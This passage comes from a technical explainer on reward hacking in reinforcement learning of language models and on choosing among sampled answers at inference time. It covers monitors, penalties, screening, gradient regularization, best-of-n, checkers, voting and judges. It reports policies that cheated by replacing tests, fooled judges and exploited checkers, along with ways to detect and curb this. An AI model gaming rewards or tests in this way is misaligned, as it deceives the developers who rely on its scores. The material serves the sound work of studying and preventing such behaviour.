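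The developer should also read responses that earned high rewards, since a plot can't show how the policy earned them. A preference reward model ranks the responses, so the developer can start at the top of the list. A checker gives every pass the same score, so it is better to draw passes at random and add some from prompts that the policy used to fail. If 5% of passes are exploits, a random sample of 50 passes will contain no exploits about 8% of the time, and a sample of 100 will contain none less than 1% of the time.

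Response length is easy to monitor and can change before anything else looks wrong. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model to predict which of two research ideas would do better, with rewards for the right label and the right format. After more than 23,000 steps, responses became much longer and the reward dropped sharply. Length then fell to nine tokens and stayed there, with the model giving labels without any reasoning, while the reward recovered to its earlier level. The paper calls this reward hacking, but predictions seem to have been about as accurate as before, so the change is a failure only if the developer wanted the reasoning too.

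KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, which helps in choosing when to run more demanding checks. It can't reliably detect reward hacking by itself, because a policy can move a long way without losing quality, and a small, targeted change can exploit a reward while KL divergence stays low.

Once the score on the stronger check has clearly fallen, the developer can keep the checkpoint where it peaked. This is often enough for a preference reward model, whose errors grow gradually. If the policy has found an exploit in a checker, it is safer to fix the checker and restart from a checkpoint from before the exploit, because cheating can carry over to other tasks. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the stronger check slightly inflates that score, so the final evaluation should use different prompts.

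### Remedies

The most direct fix is to add checks. *Kevin* gave zero reward to any program that still used the ready-made operations it was supposed to replace. It also switched to the stronger starting model so that honest solutions would earn rewards more often.

When a developer can recognise an exploit but can't remove the opportunity for it, a monitor can flag suspicious responses during training. *Steering RL Training* compares subtracting a penalty from the reward for flagged responses with screening, which leaves those responses out of the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating from 79% to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening was slightly less effective because it did nothing about related behaviour, such as replacing the test while also giving a correct answer. Models trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without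 the opportunity to cheat, which the researchers could not explain.

Real monitors make mistakes. When the researchers reversed 10% of a perfect monitor's verdicts, cheating averaged 15% across three runs, because one run learned the exploit. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose that a pass earns 1 and a flag subtracts 1, the same ratio as in the experiment. On average, a right answer earns $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$, an exploit earns $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, and an honest failure earns $0 - 0.1 = -0.1$. On a problem that the policy can't solve, cheating therefore still earns more than failing honestly. A penalty above 1.25 would reverse that order, but the researchers did not test one. A larger penalty would also take more reward away from right answers that the monitor flags by mistake, and with a monitor that was 70% accurate, such mistakes already made the trained model worse at coding.

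A monitor can work well without high overall accuracy. One probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, was right only 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it kept cheating at 0% in every run. The researchers suggest it may have detected early signs of cheating. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, involves telling the model during training that the exploit is acceptable and removing that instruction afterwards. It gave modest protection, and results varied widely between runs.

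For preference reward models, developers can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and refit the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. With the illustrative values above, two rounds would raise the gain at $d = 4.48$ from 1.79 to 3.03. The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

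A KL penalty did much less in their experiments. It made the gold score level off earlier but did not raise it at any given KL divergence, so it worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Ackermann and colleagues propose gradient regularization as a replacement for the KL penalty. If $J(\phi)$ is the average reward of a policy with weights $\phi$, training maximises

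$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages policies whose reward would change sharply if their weights changed slightly. To apply it, the researchers calculate the gradient, move the weights a small step along it, calculate the gradient again and use the difference.

The argument for this method is that exploits tend to sit on narrow peaks of the reward. If a small change of wording greatly raises the score of a response without making it much better, the score must be wrong for at least one of the two versions. Suppose that a share $P$ of response pairs are very similar, with true rewards that differ by at most $\ell$ but scores that differ by more than a larger amount $K$. The reward model's Bradley–Terry loss must then exceed that of the true reward by at least

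$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(\ell)\big)^2 P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $K = 3$, $\ell = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, the excess is at least 0.022. Steering the policy away from such pairs removes this source of error.

In the GSM8K experiment, the size of the gradient rose just as the policy began to fool the judge, so it may also serve as a warning sign. Gradient regularization prevented the collapse and produced a more accurate model. It also did better than a KL penalty when training with preference reward models, and it kept a policy trained with rule-based math rewards from concentrating on the format. The mathematical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, so support for the method comes mainly from the experiments. The argument also covers only narrow peaks. A reward model that consistently favours longer answers, or a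 checker that accepts every program with a certain trick, can be wrong over a wide, flat region, where the penalty does not push the policy away.

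## Choosing among sampled answers at inference time

A reward can also improve a model's answers after training. The simplest method is best-of-n, which samples $n$ responses and returns the one that scores highest. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, Wu (2025) notes that such methods are most useful when fine-tuning is impossible or too expensive.

At least one of the $n$ responses has to be correct, which researchers call coverage, and the selector has to pick a correct one. Drawing more samples improves coverage but can leave selection no better, or make it worse. Selection is also harder than scoring was in training, because a user's new question has no stored answer to compare the responses with.

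### Coverage and selection

Coverage is another name for pass@k. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt has a coverage of $1 - (1-p)^n$ after $n$ independent attempts.

An imperfect checker limits how much of this coverage reaches the user. Let $t$ and $f$ again be the chances that the checker accepts a right response and a wrong one. It then accepts a share $s = tp + f(1-p)$ of all responses. Suppose the selector picks at random among the accepted responses and returns nothing if there are none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the user gets a right answer with probability

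$$\frac{tp}{s}\,\big(1 - (1-s)^n\big).$$

Increasing the number of samples, $n$, raises the chance that the checker accepts at least one response, but it doesn't change the share of accepted responses that are right.

For example, suppose 10% of a model's responses are right, and the checker accepts all of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, it accepts 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted response is right about 69% of the time.

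| Samples | Coverage | User gets a right answer | User gets a wrong answer | User gets no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 54.6% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| 32 | 96.6% | 68.5% | 30.8% | 0.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 69.0% | 31.0% | 0.0% |

Sampling more than 32 responses adds almost nothing, but halving the checker's false-positive rate would raise the limit to 82%. The model can also stop at the first accepted response, since later ones are no more likely to be right. In this example, that takes about seven samples on average. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, early stopping matched the success rate of a fixed plan while using 5–25% less of the budget.

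Coverage grows more slowly with repeated attempts because real problems differ in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar calculates from the measured success rates that coverage would be only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Difficulty also affects how much a user can trust an accepted answer. With the same checker, an accepted answer is right 95% of the time on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 17% of the time on one it solves 1% of the time.

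### Repeated sampling in 2024

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, sampled up to 10,000 responses per problem in math, programming and formal proof. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt. With 250 attempts, its coverage, the share of issues solved by at least one attempt, reached 56%. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Five attempts by DeepSeek covered 29.6% of the issues for a total of $10.80, while a single attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

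These are coverage figures, because the tests that picked out successful patches also decided whether an issue counted as solved. A developer with a new bug may not have a test for it. The tests were also unreliable, giving different results for the same patch on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues. In CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, known correct solutions failed the tests on 35 of the 122 problems that the researchers could check.

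Brown and colleagues tested three ways to select a math answer without a reference answer: taking the most common final answer, taking the response that ArmoRM scored highest, and taking a majority vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The selector that improved most raised its accuracy from 40.5% to 41.4%.

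Voting levels off because it converges on whichever answer the model gives most often. If 30% of responses give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 10%, a large enough vote almost always succeeds. If the most common answer is a mistake shared by 40% of responses, a larger vote is more likely to fail. A right answer that appears once in a thousand samples counts toward coverage, but voting won't select it.

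A reward model could in principle find such an answer. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to GSM8K problems whose final answers matched the reference. More than 90% used sound reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved, so a good judge would have had sound reasoning to recognize. But ArmoRM was particularly poor at selecting answers, even though scoring every response took extra computation.

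Later selectors have done better on some tasks. Iyengar reports that Weaver, which combines the scores of many weaker judges and reward models, selected a correct answer to 86% of MATH-500 problems when choosing among 4 responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and 93% when choosing among 64. Selection by language-model judges reached about 81%. On the science questions in GPQA, however, Weaver reached only about 43%, while a single call to a judge reached 46–49%.

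### When wrong programs pass

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied whether a weak model can match a strong one by generating programs until one passes the tests. They selected programs using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests and checked whether they were correct using much larger test suites. Even with unlimited sampling, a weak model can't catch up if its accepted programs are correct less often than the strong model's first attempts. This was true of several models compared with GPT-4o.

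The accepted programs of weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models pass the original HumanEval tests more often, at rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because the first is a share of accepted programs and the second is a share of wrong programs, which stronger models produce less often. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. About 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

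A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure the checker's errors again. Reward models with a fixed pass mark have a similar problem. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed the mark more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the mark for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

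Wrong answers can also do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a right program a value of 1, no program a value of 0 and an accepted wrong program a cost of $c$. Returning an accepted program is worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds

$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 4$, the threshold is 80%, so the checker in the earlier example would do more harm than good. In the HumanEval experiments with this value of $c$, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models plotted, even though computing was treated as free. The models solved the easy problems in the first few attempts, so the programs accepted later came mostly from hard problems, where more of the accepted programs were wrong. When $c$ was lower, the best number varied between models. Accepted programs that were wrong also followed naming and commenting rules less well than correct ones.

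### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-n leaves the model's weights alone, but the responses that users see still come from a different distribution. If no two responses tie, the KL divergence of that distribution from the model's own depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. For a single sample, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

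$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(n u^{n-1})\big] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 2.5 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) at $n = 32$, 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10.0 at $n = 60{,}000$, the largest sample Gao and colleagues used. Each doubling of $n$ doubles the compute needed to generate answers but adds at most 0.7 nats.

As $n$ grows, the choice depends more on the highest scores. Iyengar proves that accuracy approaches the share of right answers among the top-scoring responses, however accurate the reward model is on the rest. If unusual wrong answers get the highest scores, accuracy falls, as it did for some reward models in Preference Proxy Evaluations.

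Pass-or-fail scores behave differently because all the accepted responses tie. As $n$ grows, the chosen response comes to resemble a random draw from everything the checker accepts, and the divergence levels off at $\log(1/s)$, which is 1.9 nats for the checker that accepts 14.5% of responses. On a single problem, the effect of the checker's false positives therefore has a fixed limit, whereas a reward model's errors can get worse with more samples.

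### Checks that work without a reference answer

Some checks still work when a user asks a new question that has no stored answer. Lean can check a proof of a formal statement, code can run on tests the user supplies, and a program can check a response against requirements stated in the prompt. RewardAgent does the last of these and also checks factuality by looking for evidence.

Peng and colleagues tested RewardAgent on 500 TriviaQA questions and the instructions in IFEval and CELLO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-4o each wrote 32 responses to every prompt. RewardAgent, with GPT-4o-mini running its checks, chose better responses than its preference reward model, ArmoRM, did alone. Results improved further when the researchers picked the right check for each dataset themselves. They show the scores in charts rather than a table.

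The gain on IFEval is unsurprising because both RewardAgent and the benchmark use programs to test whether a response follows instructions. TriviaQA gives stronger evidence that checks can help without a reference answer. By default, the factuality check relied on what GPT-4o-mini knew, yet it still helped choose among responses from the stronger GPT-4o.

RewardAgent also used more compute, because its checks take several language-model calls while ArmoRM scores a response in one pass. Peng and colleagues did not compare RewardAgent with a majority vote. Voting would have been a low-compute alternative for TriviaQA's short answers, but it can't choose among 32 differently worded responses to an open-ended instruction.

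### Spending more computing on judgement

A reward model that outputs a single number gives the same response the same score every time, but a judge that writes out its reasoning can reach different verdicts, so a developer can sample several and combine them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM for this purpose in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The model takes a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the responses and scores each one from 1 to 10. They trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when its highest score went to the response known to be best and −1 otherwise.

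DeepSeek-GRM judges the same responses repeatedly, in a different order each time, and adds up the scores. With 32 judgements, a response's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties are less likely than with a single score out of 10. Liu and colleagues also trained a second reward model to rate the judgements, so they could discard the lower-rated half before adding up the scores.

The table compares DeepSeek-GRM with a Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, on compatible data. RMB is another benchmark for reward models.

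| Scorer | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, better 16 of 32 judgements | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Repeated judging raised the average, and eight judgements gave most of the gain (70.6). On correctness, however, 32 judgements added only 0.6 points, and even the filtered version scored 3.5 points below the Bradley–Terry model, which needs only one pass. These benchmarks test how well a model judges fixed sets of responses, so they don't show whether using the same compute to sample more responses and take a vote would have helped more.

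Iyengar's experiments come closer to answering that question, and they show that repeated judging sometimes fails because judges often make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also that of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so the share of accepted answers that were right fell slightly. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and 4.8 points with 64.

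Those comparisons give the nine-call method more computing. If a judgement takes as much computing as a response, a budget of 64 calls allows 32 responses judged once or 6 responses judged nine times. Across a range of equal budgets, always using nine calls scored 1.7 points below the best split between responses and judgements on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always using one call scored only 0.1 and 2.6 points below it. Some extra judging was therefore worthwhile on GPQA, but not nine calls for every response at every budget.

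### Writing a new answer from several drafts

A model can read several drafts and write a final answer instead of choosing one of them. By combining sound steps from different drafts, it could reach a right answer even when every draft is wrong, so coverage no longer strictly limits accuracy. But it can also introduce new mistakes or follow an error that several drafts share.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, from researchers at Meta and two universities, identifies two weaknesses in earlier versions of this method. The model had not learned to write drafts for later combination, so many were redundant. Training also often used drafts from other models, which differed from those the model had to combine in practice. The paper's method, ParaGator, trains both stages on the model's own current output. It trains the drafting stage to raise coverage (pass@k) and the combining stage to raise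 pass@1, the accuracy of the final answer.

The two stages need different goals, as a small example shows. Suppose one approach solves half of all problems, another solves the other half, and the model can't tell in advance which to use. A model that always uses the first approach and one that picks an approach at random for each draft both succeed half the time on a single attempt. With four drafts, the first model still solves only half the problems, while the second solves about 94%. Training for pass@k therefore favors the second model, while training for pass@1 favors neither.

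The paper reports that ParaGator did better than existing methods of this kind on competition math and scientific reasoning. A fair comparison with voting must include the compute used in the last step. If each of eight drafts has 10,000 tokens, the model must read 80,000 tokens and then write another answer, so voting should use at least nine drafts. The extra drafts matter most when the vote has few samples, since voting in the 2024 experiments gained almost nothing beyond about 100 samples.

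The researchers also found that judges used as rewards in training worked best when they had been trained on the current policy's responses. These judges beat judges trained on other models' responses, as well as GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model that had only been given instructions. The experiments concern training, but they suggest that a judge used to select answers should also be trained on responses from the model it will judge.

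### Which selector to use

The choice depends mainly on what the developer can check without knowing the answer.

| Available at deployment | Reasonable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A formal statement to prove | Sample until Lean accepts a proof | The statement may not mean what the user intended |
| Tests for a program | Run the tests, then rank the programs that pass | The tests may miss bugs |
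| Requirements in the prompt that code can test | Discard responses that fail, then rank the rest with a reward model | A response can meet every requirement and still be poor |
| Short answers that a program can compare | Take a majority vote | The model's most common answer may be wrong |
| Only an open-ended request | Use a reward model or judge on a modest number of samples | The highest scores may reflect length or style |

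Combining a checker with a vote can work well. Suppose that 10% of responses give the right answer, 20% give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered. A vote alone would pick the common mistake. A checker that accepts every right response and a random 5% of wrong ones would leave 10% of the original sample with the right answer, 1% with the common mistake and 3.5% with other mistakes. Picking one of these accepted responses at random would be right at most about 69% of the time, but with enough samples, a vote among them would almost always be right. If the checker always accepts the common mistake, however, that answer outnumbers the right one by two to one and wins the vote.

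A selector can also make results worse when there are few answers to choose from. Iyengar studied an agent that repairs software and a language model that estimates the probability that each patch works. With a single attempt per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues. Rejecting patches with an estimate below 50% lowered that to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some working patches. With two or more attempts, picking the patch with the highest estimate did better than any fixed cut-off.

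Sampling from a second model adds variety, but often less than a developer might expect. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B tend to fail on the same MATH problems, so mixing them raised the success rate by only 1.6 points. It would have risen by 5 points if their failures had been independent.

Because the best choice depends on the task, model and budget, Iyengar recommends a small trial. The developer collects problems with known answers, typically samples 8 to 64 responses to each, and records which are correct and which the selector accepts. The SPLIT method uses these records to divide the budget between sampling and judging. On problems outside the trial, its best version for each task came within 0.8 points of the best division found in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Many of the responses came from models released in 2024 or earlier, so a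 developer should copy the procedure rather than the budgets it chose. The trial problems must also resemble users' questions, and the responses must come from the model that will answer those questions.
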